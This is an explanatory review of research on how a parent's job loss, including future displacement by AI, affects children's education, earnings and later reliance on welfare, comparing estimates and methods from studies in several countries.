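# Effects of AI-driven job displacement on children and the next generation

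## How a parent's lost job can reach a child

Displacement is the loss of a job because an employer closes, shrinks or no longer needs the work, not because of the worker's conduct. Economists have measured its effect on workers' pay for more than thirty years. Newer studies follow the workers' children to see whether they leave school earlier, earn less as adults or have worse health. Unger, Bika and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Scarred or Spared?* and warn of a cycle in which unemployment in one generation causes more of it in the next. Artificial intelligence makes the question more urgent because, if AI takes over work that parents now do, their children could suffer some of the harm long after the parents have found other jobs.

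Nobody can yet directly observe how losing a job to AI affects a worker's children into adulthood. A child who was eight when AI displaced a parent in 2025 will turn 30 in 2047. Many forecasts rest on AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. Manning and Aguirre (2026) stress in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* that only some of these potential changes to jobs will end in job loss. The main evidence therefore comes from earlier events, such as factory closures, mass layoffs and the decline of whole industries. Applying it to AI is an inference, and even for the earlier layoffs, estimates of the effects on children vary between studies.

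### What displaced parents lose

Job loss affects children first through the parent's pay. The effect on pay is hard to study because of selection, meaning that workers who lose jobs may already differ from those who keep them. An employer cutting one job in ten may pick people who are often ill, and their children might have struggled at school even without the layoff. Researchers therefore concentrate on plant closures and mass layoffs, which end many jobs at one workplace at once and are not caused by any individual worker.

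Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, established the approach used in this work. They used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow people with at least six years at one employer who then left a firm that had shrunk by 30 percent or more. Their simplest estimates use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had earned $2,804 a year less than stably employed workers in 1974–79, and they earned $8,008 less in 1986 (all in 1987 dollars). The estimated yearly loss is the increase in that gap, about $5,200. A before-and-after comparison would put the loss at only about $2,100 because it leaves out the raises these workers would have received. The method assumes that the gap would otherwise have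 stayed constant, as it roughly had until a year or two before the layoffs.

Workers displaced between 1980 and 1986 lost an average of 40 percent of their earlier earnings in the first year and 27 percent in the fifth. Unemployment could explain at most about a quarter of the cumulative loss. Most of the rest came from lower pay in later jobs, so a family's income could stay lower for years after the parent was back at work. Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less than before in the fifth year, compared with 17 percent less for those who found work in the same narrowly defined industry.

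These figures could be too high or too low. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one employer throughout, and who therefore had unusually steady careers. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) found that a restriction of this kind can double the estimated loss. But Jacobson and colleagues also left out the roughly one quarter of departing workers who had no further earnings in Pennsylvania's records. Including them would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points, though some had probably just moved out of state.

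Bertheau and colleagues applied one research design to seven European countries, which makes their results easier to compare than a collection of separate national studies:

| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% |
| France | 20% | 12% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% |
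| Spain | 46% | 33% |

Much of the difference comes from whether people work again. Five years later, displacement had raised the chance of being out of work by roughly 5 percentage points in Denmark, Sweden and France, and by 15 to 18 points in Italy, Spain and Portugal.

Workers also lose more when they are laid off during high unemployment. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records to add up American men's lost earnings over twenty years, discounting later losses. Men whose long-held jobs ended in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 percent. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) found that men in Germany who were laid off in recessions earned about 15 percent less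 for at least 15 years. Unemployment insurance there replaced only about a quarter of the lost earnings, since it doesn't make up for lower wages once people return to work.

Averages like these hide very different outcomes. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) used Swedish registers and found that earnings fell by 24 percent in the short run, with about a third of that loss remaining after ten years. The hardest-hit tenth lost almost half their earnings, eight times the loss of the least affected tenth. Older workers and those with less schooling did worst. In West Germany, *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that the most common outcome was a loss of just three months' pay spread over five years, and that roughly a quarter of displaced workers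 came out ahead. A small group with catastrophic losses pulls the average down. Even people of similar age and education in the same role at the same firm fared very differently. An average effect on children may therefore combine many families that hardly noticed the layoff with a few that never recovered. Davis and von Wachter similarly note that many job losses in the United States, perhaps most, involve little hardship. Researchers who study mass layoffs deliberately select the job losses that do the most harm.

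Parents of school-age children tend to be at an age when losing a job can reduce earnings for many years. *The Effect of Labor Market Shocks across the Life Cycle* (Salvanes, Willage and Willén, 2022) found that Norwegians displaced in their twenties almost fully recovered within four years, and that many in their late fifties would have retired soon anyway. Those in between still earned less 15 years later.

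Losing a job to technology may hurt a worker's earnings more than losing one for other reasons. Goldman Sachs economists, whose work Fortune (2026) reported, tracked more than 20,000 Americans and identified those who lost jobs in the occupations that technology was shrinking fastest. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Because the economists identified technology's role by occupation, some of these workers may have lost their jobs for other reasons. Still, the result fits the Pennsylvania finding that people who must leave their old line of work lose more.

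The most recent American figures are less precise about cause. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and 66 percent of them were working again in January 2026. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

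### The routes from parent to child

A parent's lost job affects children most directly through money, because the parent has less to spend on food, books, childcare and tuition. In *The Kids Aren't Alright*, Britto, Melo and Sampaio (2022) linked Brazilian employment records to the school records of 37 million children and found that a layoff cut the parent's labor income by 45 percent over two years. Some parents moved children from private schools to weaker public ones, and children aged 14 to 17 became more likely to take informal jobs. The damage to schooling was largest in the poorest quarter of families and absent among the richest, as one would expect if money were the main cause.

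A parent who loses a job has more time, and spending it with a child now means less in lost wages. That could help the child. *The Impact of Job Loss on Parental Time Investment* (2023) starts from this possibility, noting that active time with a parent appears to build children's skills. Whether the extra time helps probably depends on how the parent is coping. Britto and colleagues concluded that any such benefit in Brazil was too small to offset the harm from the job loss.

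A parent's job loss can affect a child through the parent's stress and illness. A survey described by Equitable Growth, a US research organization, found more depressive symptoms among mothers who had lost both a job and a substantial part of the household's income. Mothers who lost a job without losing much income showed no such increase, and parents in that position reported more positive time with their children. These groups may have differed in other ways, but the survey suggests that much of the strain comes from the lost income. Physical health can suffer too. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men to national death records and found higher death rates among those who had been displaced. Some children whose parent is laid off may therefore also lose that parent.

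Families can also break up or move. In Norway, Salvanes and colleagues found that workers displaced in mid-career were more likely to end their marriages and had fewer children afterward. The effects of moving are harder to judge. The German workers who recovered fastest often changed region straight away, while Athey and colleagues found that few of the Swedes with the largest losses moved toward new jobs. A move may restore a parent's pay but separate the child from their school and friends.

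In the United States, a parent's job loss can also affect a child through health insurance, which often comes with the job. Sullivan and von Wachter list reduced coverage among the known results of displacement. A family that loses coverage may put off a child's care. This effect is largely absent in countries with universal healthcare, such as Norway.

Some effects reach children whose own parents kept their jobs. When a large employer closes, the town collects less tax, and its schools may have less to spend. *The Long-Run Effects of Recessions on Education and Income* (Stuart, 2017) lists schools, neighborhoods and classmates among the things a local downturn could make worse. A study that compares the children of laid-off and retained workers in the same town would miss this part of the harm, because it affects both groups.

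Finally, a layoff can inform a child's choice of career. A teenager who sees a parent's trade collapse may conclude that it no longer pays and choose another. Huttunen and Riukula (2019) considered this kind of response in their study of career choices in Finland, *Parental Job Loss and Children's Careers*. The response need not be harmful, since a child who avoids a shrinking occupation may earn more than one who follows a parent into it.

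### Why theory does not settle the sign

Most of these channels point toward harm, but an important exception for teenagers is the opportunity cost of schooling, the wage a student gives up by studying instead of working. When jobs for school leavers disappear, that cost falls, which gives students more reason to stay in education. Stuart reviews the theory and finds no clear prediction about the size, or even the direction, of a recession's long-run effect on education.

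An example with invented numbers shows how the two forces can cancel. Suppose college tuition is $10,000 a year, a school leaver in town can earn $20,000, and the parents will contribute $6,000 a year if their daughter enrolls. Her own yearly cost of studying is 10,000 + 20,000 − 6,000 = $24,000. Then the plant closes and her parents can no longer contribute, which adds $6,000 to her cost. But local work is now scarce, and her expected earnings, allowing for months without a job, fall to $14,000. Her cost is now 10,000 + 14,000 = $24,000, the same as before the plant closed.

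Changing one number tips the balance. If her father was one of a few people laid off in a thriving city, she could still earn $20,000, and college would cost her $30,000. If the plant closed but her parents had savings and kept paying, the cost would fall to $18,000. Her family's access to cash also matters, because she has to pay tuition upfront, while forgone wages require no payment. In the original example, the closure raises the tuition money she must find each year from $4,000 to $10,000. A liquidity-constrained family, one with too little savings or credit to keep up its spending when income falls, may be unable to pay even if the degree is as good an investment as before. Economists disagree about how often such short-term limits keep students out of college.

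There is no reason to expect job loss to affect all children in the same way. A layoff that hits a single family mostly cuts its income. The collapse of a local industry also lowers the wages teenagers could earn, which gives them less reason to leave school. A six-year-old is too young to leave school for work, so the effect on her depends on whether extra time with a parent makes up for less money and more stress.

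### Reading the estimates

Comparing places also raises a selection problem, because average earnings in a county may fall when its better-off families leave. An instrumental variable addresses this with an outside source of variation that changes the cause under study and affects the outcome only through that cause. Stuart predicted each American county's job losses in the 1980–82 recession from its existing industries and how those industries fared nationally. A county full of steel mills was likely to have a bad recession no matter which families left, so he used only the part of the earnings decline that the industry mix predicted. The method fails if steel counties would have diverged from others anyway, for instance because their schools were already getting worse.

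Researchers often report effects on test scores or behavior in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that lets them compare results from different scales. On a test with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. Mari and Keizer found in *Parental Job Loss and Early Child Development in the Great Recession* that parental job loss in Ireland raised young children's problem behavior by 0.05 to 0.08 SD, equivalent to about one point on that scale. That effect would be hard to notice in one child, but it can matter across a population.

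Many studies measure adult outcomes by earnings rank, a person's position from 1 to 100 among people of the same age. Someone at rank 60 earns more than about 60 percent of them. Ranks let researchers compare generations even when wages and prices have changed.

The rank–rank slope is the number of income ranks a child gains, on average, for each extra rank of the parent. With a slope of 0.3, children whose parents stand ten ranks higher end up three ranks higher on average. A steeper slope means less intergenerational mobility, because children's incomes depend more on those of their parents. The slope can't reliably predict how a layoff that pushes a father down ten ranks will affect his son, because it also reflects everything else that better-paid parents tend to have, such as more education, and a father keeps his education when he loses his job. The son could end up less than three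 ranks below where he would otherwise have been, or more than three if the layoff also brings illness or divorce.

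## Comparing children of laid-off and retained workers

The rank–rank slope can't show what a layoff does to a particular family, so economists have followed children into adulthood. They find parents who had similar incomes or jobs before some of them were laid off, and compare how the two groups' children turn out. The comparison is reliable only if the matching removes selection, meaning differences between laid-off and retained parents that would have affected their children even without the layoff.

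### Firm closures in Canada

Later researchers often compare their results with a Canadian study. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) uses administrative records that follow more than 39,000 father-son pairs from 1978 to 1999. It compares sons whose fathers lost their jobs in a firm closure when the sons were in their early teens with similar sons whose fathers did not.

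In Canada, the sons of displaced fathers earned about 9 percent less a year as adults than the sons of fathers who kept their jobs. *Parental Job Loss and Children's Socioeconomic Disadvantage* (Eskelinen, Jernström and Salokangas, 2025), a comparable study in Finland, reports that between ages 25 and 33 the Canadian sons were also 4 percentage points more likely to receive unemployment benefits and 2 points more likely to receive social assistance, a last-resort payment for people with very little income. The harm fell mainly on sons whose families had been at the bottom of the income distribution, so their losses must have been well above the 9 percent average.

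### Closures and layoffs in the United States

*Parental Income Shocks and Outcomes of Disadvantaged Youth in the United States* (Page, Stevens and Lindo, 2009), which shares two authors with the Canadian study, found a more complicated result for American families. It used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has tracked families and their grown children since 1968, to compare children whose household head lost a job before the child turned 16 with children whose household head never did. The researchers matched families on income three to five years before the job loss, because pay often starts to fall while a firm is still struggling. Families without a job loss have no such date, so the researchers randomly assigned each of their children a reference age, drawn from the ages at which the other children's parents had lost their jobs.

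They ran the analysis twice, once counting both layoffs and firm closures and once counting closures only. The estimates for children below allow for the parent's education, industry and state:

| Outcome | Layoffs and closures | Closures only |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's earnings, one year later | −36% | −32% |
| Parent's earnings, six or more years later | −26% | −23% |
| Family income, one year later | −21% | −21% |
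| Child finished high school | −4.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Child attended some college | −8.2 points | −1.5 points |
| Child's earnings as an adult | −9% | +2% |

None of the three estimates of how closures affected children differs reliably from zero, even though parents lost about as much income in closures as in the wider group of job losses. If the lost income had harmed the children in the wider group, closures should have caused similar harm. Those children's worse outcomes more likely reflect differences between the workers employers chose to lay off and those they kept.

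Other results in the study support this reading. Before any job loss, household heads in the wider displaced group earned about $41,500 a year, compared with $52,300 for those who kept their jobs. For those displaced by closures, the gap was only about $1,700. Controlling for the parent's education, industry and state reduced the estimated effect on the child's family income from about 9 percent to 7 percent in the wider group, mostly because of education. Since these differences accounted for part of the effect, others that the survey didn't record may account for more of it. The closure estimate stayed near zero with or without these controls.

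Besides selection, stigma is another possible explanation. Eskelinen and colleagues point out that a closure may carry less stigma than a layoff, because everyone at the workplace loses their job at once. A parent whom the employer singled out may take the job loss harder, and so may the children. In that case layoffs would do more damage than closures, and part of the 9 percent would be a true effect. Closures also involve some selection. Page and colleagues note that more able workers may leave a failing firm before it closes, and that less skilled people are more likely to work in firms that close.

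The closure estimate is also very imprecise, because it rests on only 242 children whose parents went through a closure. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of about 12 percent to a gain of about 18 percent. The Canadian loss of 9 percent lies inside that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Employers' choice of whom to lay off cannot explain the Canadian result, because it also comes from closures. Schmidpeter (2020), in *The Long-Term Labor Market Effects of Parental Unemployment*, raises a different doubt about that result, which he takes from Nathaniel Hilger's research on American layoffs. Fathers at firms that later close may already differ from fathers at firms that survive.

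The American effects also varied widely with family income. Among children whose family income was below 1.5 times the poverty line, a closure lowered the chance of finishing high school by 36 percentage points and of attending college by 16 points. Their family incomes as adults were about 39 percent lower. Children from families above twice the poverty line showed no such harm, although their parents' incomes had fallen by a fifth. The direction of these results fits the Canadian finding, but their sizes are unreliable because the poorer group contained only 393 children, most of whom had not experienced a closure. In the still smaller group below the poverty line, closures appeared to reduce teenage pregnancy by 49 points, which the paper itself calls implausibly large.

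### Smaller effects in the Nordic countries

Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage (2007) found that job loss in Norway had no significant effect on the workers' children. They used linked employer and employee records to study displacement in 1986 and 1987, and measured the children's earnings in 1999–2001. Job loss did appear to reduce the earnings and employment of the workers themselves. The study also found that children's earnings depended less on their parents' earnings in Norway than in the United States or Britain, so a temporary or even lasting fall in a father's pay would matter less to his son.

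Mörk, Sjögren and Svaleryd (2020) studied workplace closures in Sweden and found similar results, according to a summary by Eskelinen and colleagues. Children's grades at the end of compulsory school fell slightly after a mother lost her job, but not after a father did. Children were no more likely to be hospitalized during the ten years after the closure.

In Finland, Huttunen and Riukula did find lower earnings among children of displaced fathers. Schmidpeter puts their estimate of the loss at about 600 euros a year at age 30. A father's job can help his children in ways other than income, such as when a child gets a first job at his workplace. Huttunen and Riukula found that job loss weakens such connections. The children also tended to choose careers with lower predicted earnings. Even if savings or benefits replaced all of the family's lost income, the child might therefore still start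 work at a disadvantage.

Eskelinen and colleagues studied more serious trouble in early adulthood, using plant closures in Finland between 1990 and 1993, when the country's banks were in crisis and its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed. The depression was so severe that plants closed largely for reasons unrelated to the quality of their workers. The sample covers children up to age 17 whose parents worked at private workplaces with 10 to 1,000 employees. It contains about 28,000 observations of children whose father's plant closed and 14,000 of children whose mother's plant closed, with many more for comparison.

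Displaced fathers had worked at much smaller plants than fathers in the comparison group, with 71 employees on average instead of 165, and had earned slightly less. The study corrected for this by giving more weight to comparison families that most resembled the displaced ones. The two groups then had the same average age, education, earnings, job tenure and plant size, among other things. The method can't correct for differences the registers don't record.

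By age 29, a father's job loss in a closure raised the share of children who had ever received social assistance by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 35 percent. It raised the share who had ever received unemployment benefits by 0.8 points, from a base of 63 percent. A mother's job loss had nearly the same effects, and also added 0.9 points to the share who had spent a year outside work, education and training while earning very little. Receiving unemployment benefits once by 29 is hardly a sign of lasting trouble in a country where most people do so, but counting only people with at least two or three years of a given outcome barely changed the results.

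In Finland, as in the United States, the estimated effects are larger when mass layoffs are counted along with plant closures. Including layoffs in which at least 30 percent of a plant's workers lost their jobs raised the estimated effect of a father's job loss on social assistance from 1.4 to 2.3 points, and the effect on unemployment benefits from 0.8 to 1.7 points. The researchers suspect that part of the increase comes from selection. Unlike the American estimates, the Finnish ones stay above zero when only closures are counted.

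Sons did somewhat worse than daughters in Finland. A father's job loss worsened all three outcomes for sons, but for daughters it clearly raised only the use of social assistance. *Gender Difference in Intergenerational Effects of Laid-off Parents* examines the restructuring of state-owned firms in China, in which more than 50 million workers lost their jobs between 1993 and 2004. Here, by contrast, the younger a girl was when her father was laid off, the less schooling she got and the more likely she was to do manual work. Boys' schooling did not suffer, and it rose when the mother was laid off. Fu, Zhu and Cheng interpret this as a sign that families short of money protected their sons' education first. Even so, fathers' layoffs did not reduce the adult earnings of either sons or daughters.

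### Austria: comparing only families with a job loss

Schmidpeter tried to avoid the selection problem by leaving out retained workers. All 3,767 children in his Austrian sample had a parent who became unemployed between 1987 and 1989, and only the timing differed. Austrian children enter either an academic or a vocational track at about age 10, and their parents have a large say in the choice. Schmidpeter compared children who were 10 when the family's main earner lost work with children who were 12, whose families had already chosen a track. Family income fell by about 30 percent in both groups and recovered at the same slow pace, so the size of the income loss can't explain differences between the two groups of children.

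About 25 percent of the children in the younger group eventually earned a university degree, compared with 30 percent in the older group. University was nearly free, but Austria had no extensive student loan system, and the law required parents to support a child who studied. Schmidpeter argues that unemployed parents became pessimistic about their future earnings and avoided the academic track because it might commit them to years of support. He cannot rule out that some children's grades fell too low for that track, though schools had some freedom to admit them anyway.

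Incomes did not differ at ages 29 to 31. By ages 35 to 37, the younger group earned roughly 1,500 to 3,500 euros a year less in the upper half of the income distribution. People on the vocational track start work sooner, and their extra experience offsets the earnings they lose by not attending university until graduates overtake them. Schmidpeter estimates that lower education accounts for up to 45 percent of the loss.

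This design measures only the additional harm from a parent losing a job just before an important decision, because the children in the comparison group also lived through a parent's job loss. The full effect could be larger if a parent's unemployment when the child is 12 also does damage, for example by discouraging a later move to the academic track, which around 30 percent of vocational pupils eventually made.

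### Why the estimates differ

| Country and study | Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Oreopoulos and colleagues | Father's firm closed or no job loss | Sons' adult earnings | −9% |
| United States, Page and colleagues | Layoff or closure, or no job loss | Adult earnings | −9% |
| United States, Page and colleagues | Closure or no job loss | Adult earnings | +2%, not significant |
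| Norway, Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage | Displaced or retained father | Earnings 12 to 15 years later | No significant effect |
| Sweden, Mörk, Sjögren and Svaleryd | Workplace closed or not | Grades at end of compulsory school | Small drop for mother's job loss, none for father's |
| Finland, Huttunen and Riukula | Displaced or retained father | Earnings at age 30 | About −€600 a year |
| Finland, Eskelinen and colleagues | Plant closed or not | Ever received social assistance by 29 | +1.4 points (father), +1.5 points (mother) |
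| Austria, Schmidpeter | Parent unemployed when child was 10 or 12 | University degree | −5 points |
| Austria, Schmidpeter | Parent unemployed when child was 10 or 12 | Income at 35–37, upper half | About −6% to −7% |

People often explain this spread by the welfare state, because Norway, Sweden and Finland have generous benefits and mostly small effects. Eskelinen and colleagues regard their own estimates as a lower bound for less generous countries. They calculate that closures raised the use of public support by 1 to 4 percent in Finland and by 20 to 30 percent in Canada. Much of that difference arises because far more young Finns receive such benefits in the first place, so the same number of additional recipients is a smaller percentage increase. In percentage points, a father's job loss raised sons' use of social assistance by 1.7 in Finland and 2 in Canada, and their use of unemployment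 benefits by about 1 in Finland and 4 in Canada. These comparisons are still loose, because the Finnish figures count any receipt between ages 18 and 29 and the Canadian ones refer to later ages.

Differences in how much the parents lost may matter as much as differences in benefits. In Finland, a father's job loss reduced the couple's combined earnings by 9 percent over the first two years and 5 percent over ten, a modest loss even before counting benefits. In the United States, family income was still about 20 percent lower six or more years after the job loss.

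Among the American families, a 10 percent difference in parents' income went with a difference of about 3.4 percent in children's adult earnings. If this link were entirely causal, which is surely too strong an assumption, a rough calculation implies that an American closure would lower a child's earnings by about 7 or 8 percent, and the Finnish losses would lower them by only 2 or 3 percent. The true figure for Finland would probably be lower still, since parents' incomes matter less for children's incomes in the Nordic countries. One would therefore expect small Nordic effects even if benefits did nothing for children. The Canadian estimate of 9 percent is more than lost income alone could produce, unless Canadian families lost considerably more than American ones. The sons may have suffered in other ways, some selection may remain, or chance may have pushed the estimate up.

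Estimates within a country differ partly because researchers define job loss differently. In both the United States and Finland, the effects were larger when researchers counted layoffs as well as closures. This difference in definition can't explain why closures reduced sons' earnings by 9 percent in Canada but barely affected children's grades in Sweden.

The evidence is mixed on whether a parent's job loss hurts poor children more. The damage in Canada and the United States was concentrated among poor families, and the Brazilian layoffs described earlier also hurt the schooling of poor children most. Finland shows no such pattern. Children of parents with a mid-level education may have fared worst there, though the differences are too imprecise to be sure. In Austria, parental job loss reduced university graduation about equally among children from richer and poorer homes. Differences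 in the samples may help explain these mixed results. The Finnish sample includes only parents who had held a private-sector job for at least a year, and the Austrian one only those who had worked almost all of the previous year, so neither includes many families as poor as those in which the American study found harm.

Local job prospects may matter too. Eskelinen and colleagues found that a father's job loss did more harm where unemployment in his region and occupation had risen sharply. The effect on children's use of unemployment benefits was 1.9 points larger there than where unemployment had risen least. For mothers' job loss, the pattern was, if anything, the opposite, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

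The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, partly because they differ in statistical precision. A loss of 2 or 3 percent would be too small to detect in the American closure data, whose margin of error is several times as large. The Finnish study had over a hundred times as many displaced observations and could detect a change of about one percentage point. One study may therefore report "no effect" and another a small effect even when the true effect is the same. The Norwegian finding of no significant effect is also compatible with a modest loss.

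Results can also depend on the age at which researchers measure the outcome. Huttunen and Riukula found no effect at age 16 on crime or on dropping out of work and education, but most of the problems that Eskelinen and colleagues recorded could only appear later. The Canadian earnings data cover ages 25 to 33, and the Finnish estimate of 600 euros is for age 30. If Schmidpeter had measured incomes only up to age 31, he too would have found no loss of income.

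## Comparing children by their age when the layoff came

Schmidpeter compared Austrian children whose parents had all lost work and who differed only in their age at the time. Other economists use layoffs that came too late to affect the outcome. If a father loses his job when his daughter is 20, that can't have changed the grades she got at 16. Any gap between her grades and those of similar girls whose fathers kept their jobs must come from something else about the families. Researchers can measure that gap and subtract it from the one they find for children whose parents lost jobs earlier.

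### Layoffs that came too late to matter

Pan and Ost (2014) made the simplest version of this comparison. They compared young people who were 15 to 17 when a parent lost a job with others who were 21 to 23, an age when most people have already decided whether to go to college. The two groups' families looked similar before the layoffs, but college enrollment was 10 percentage points lower among those who were 15 to 17 when the layoff came.

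The two groups could still differ for reasons that have nothing to do with timing. If more of the later layoffs came in a boom, for instance, employers may have let go mainly their weakest workers. Adding children whose parents kept their jobs helps to deal with this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 percent of children whose fathers lost a job when they were 17 enroll in college, compared with 60 percent of similar children whose fathers did not. Among children whose fathers lost a job when they were 22, the figures are 52 and 60 percent. That gap of 8 points existed without any help from the layoff, so the estimated effect of the earlier layoff is 10 − 8 = 2 points. In general:

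effect = (earlier-layoff children − their comparison group) − (later-layoff children − their comparison group)

This is difference-in-differences, with the child's age at the layoff in place of calendar time. The subtraction removes every difference between laid-off and retained families that does not vary with the child's age, including differences missing from the registers, such as the parents' abilities. The method fails if parents who lose jobs while their children are small differ from those who lose jobs later. It also works only for outcomes that are settled before the later layoffs happen. A layoff when the child is 20 can serve as the comparison for grades at 16, but not for earnings at 30, which the layoff might have reduced.

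### Small effects of American fathers' layoffs

*Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (Hilger, 2016) used American tax records to study 7 million layoffs of fathers whose children were then between 12 and 29. Family income fell sharply, but the children's college enrollment, college quality and early earnings fell only slightly.

His explanation is that parents spend little of any additional income on college, so losing $1,000 takes almost nothing away from tuition. In his doctoral thesis, according to Brown University's profile *Nathaniel Hilger*, he had also found that giving parents money as their children approached college was unlikely to raise enrollment, and he thought the result favored other tools, such as financial aid. Aid may also have softened the effect of the layoffs, since much of it depends on family income and a father's job loss can therefore lower the price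 of college. Hilger counted students as enrolled if their college had filed a tuition form with the tax authorities, but colleges need not file one for a student who pays nothing after aid. Some of the small drop in measured enrollment could therefore be students whose aid rose to cover their full bill, in which case the true effect would be even smaller.

This is hard to reconcile with the 10-point drop that Pan and Ost found. They didn't compare laid-off workers with retained ones, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because Hilger got similar, though much noisier, results when he used only laid-off fathers. His main estimate deserves more weight because it is based on so many layoffs.

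Hilger also studied firm closures, choosing his sample by rules based on those of the Canadian closure study. He found larger effects on children and concluded that selection explained the difference. Schmidpeter doubts the Canadian result because of this finding, but American closures in the 2000s can't show how much selection there was in Canada two decades earlier.

Hilger's result doesn't establish that layoffs barely matter to children. His sample excludes children claimed on tax returns by more than one man or by only their mother. Many of their parents will have separated, and Hilger acknowledges that effects on the full population could be larger. The design also can't detect effects on younger children, because the youngest in the data were 12 when their fathers lost their jobs.

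### Denmark, Norway and Canada point to different ages

Bingley, Cappellari and Ovidi (2026), in *When It Hurts the Most*, extended the approach to cover children from birth. They identified about 51,000 closures and major downsizings at private Danish workplaces between 1986 and 2017, and studied children whose mother or father had worked for the firm for at least three years. They paired each child with one of the same age and sex whose parent had a similar job, age and earnings history but did not go through a closure, which gave almost 131,000 pairs. Children who were 17 to 22 at the closure had already finished compulsory school, so the researchers used the gap within those pairs to measure selection.

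That gap was almost zero for mathematics grades and did not vary noticeably between the ages of 17 and 22. This supports the method, but it can't prove that selection was equally small among parents of infants. Before matching, displaced parents had less income and schooling than other parents, and the difference was larger for parents of adolescents than for parents of young children.

Danish children who were under 2 at the time of the layoff suffered most. Their ninth-grade mathematics marks were 0.04 SD lower, about what the researchers would expect if a school spent $1,300 less per pupil for four years. The share with no ninth-grade marks rose by 1 percentage point, from about 8 percent. At 16, these children were 2.3 percentage points more likely to still be in compulsory school and 1.4 percentage points less likely to have entered a general upper-secondary program, the more academic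 route. The strongest pupils seem not to have been harmed, as the closures did not reduce the share of children with marks in the top quarter.

In Norway, a parent's job loss harmed children most when it came in early adolescence. Carneiro, Salvanes and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Shocks Across Ages and Human Capital Formation*, studied mass layoffs and closures at workplaces with more than 20 employees. They compared the children of displaced and retained parents who lived in the same municipality, were the same age and had worked continuously for three years. A parent's job loss when the child was 11 to 16 lowered average grades at the end of compulsory school by 0.10 SD. Job loss before age 6 did less damage, and it clearly reduced grades only when the mother lost her job. Job loss between ages 6 and 10 had little lasting effect.

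Uguccioni (2021), in *The Long-Run Effects of Parental Unemployment in Childhood*, found yet another pattern in Canadian tax records. Children who were between 2 and 10 when a parent first became unemployed earned about $2,500 a year less as adults, which placed them 3 to 4 earnings ranks lower. They were also 36 percent more likely to receive welfare. The losses were smaller for children who were older than 10 when the unemployment began, and there were none for those in their late teens. Uguccioni matched families with and without unemployment using information from their tax returns, but did not use a late-layoff group to correct for selection. The late-teens result is still an informal check on selection, because lasting differences between the families should have produced losses in that group too.

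| Country and study | Outcome | Youngest children | Middle childhood | Adolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Bingley and colleagues | Mathematics marks at about 16 | −0.04 SD (ages 0–1); −0.02 SD (ages 2–5) | −0.01 SD, not significant (ages 6–11) | −0.01 SD, not significant (ages 12–16) |
| Norway, Carneiro and colleagues | Average grades at about 16 | Clear loss only when the mother lost her job (ages 0–5) | No clear effect (ages 6–10) | −0.10 SD (ages 11–16) |
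| Canada, Uguccioni | Earnings rank at 27–31 | −3 to −4 ranks (ages 2–10) | Included in the loss at ages 2–10 | Smaller, about zero in the late teens |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped the ages. If the Danish team had combined everyone under 6, as the Norwegian team did, its estimate would have been roughly 0.03 SD, a small early effect that fits easily with the Norwegian results. The conflict over adolescents is harder to explain. The Danish figures make a loss of more than about 0.04 SD unlikely at ages 12 to 16, but the Norwegian estimate is 0.10 SD.

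### Comparison groups and outcomes

The choice of comparison group is the best-tested explanation, but it explains little. Bingley and colleagues repeated their analysis without the late-layoff children, which brought it close to the Norwegian method, and the pattern across ages was broadly the same. Carneiro and colleagues did the reverse. They dropped every child whose parents had never been displaced, compared the rest by their age at the time of displacement, and still found the worst effects in adolescence.

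The age at which children look most vulnerable seems to depend partly on when they are tested. In Norway, the harm was greater the closer a parent's job loss came to the grades given at the end of compulsory school. High schools there admit pupils strictly by those grades, so a family crisis at that time can deprive a pupil of a place that is hard to win back later. The Norwegian researchers tested this pattern with national exams in fifth grade, which have no consequences for the pupil. On these exams, job loss when the child was 6 to 10 did slightly more damage than job loss before age 6, although job loss at 6 to 10 had little effect on grades at 16.

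This can't be the whole explanation, because Danish teachers' marks also help decide which kind of school a pupil attends next, but Danish adolescents lost little. The choice of mathematics doesn't explain it either, since Danish adolescents' marks in their own language also didn't fall. Some other Danish results do resemble the Norwegian ones. Mathematics marks fell by about 0.03 SD among adolescent sons, and by a similar amount among adolescents whose mothers lost their jobs, though the second estimate is less certain.

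Researchers in Norway and Canada measured earnings at similar ages but found opposite patterns. At 30, Norwegians who had been 11 to 16 when a parent lost a job had lost more earnings than those who had been 6 to 10, though the difference was smaller than for grades. In Canada, the younger group lost more. The difference between grades and earnings therefore can't explain the conflict between the two countries. The Norwegian data can't yet show the effect on the earnings of those who had been under 6, because too few of them had turned 30.

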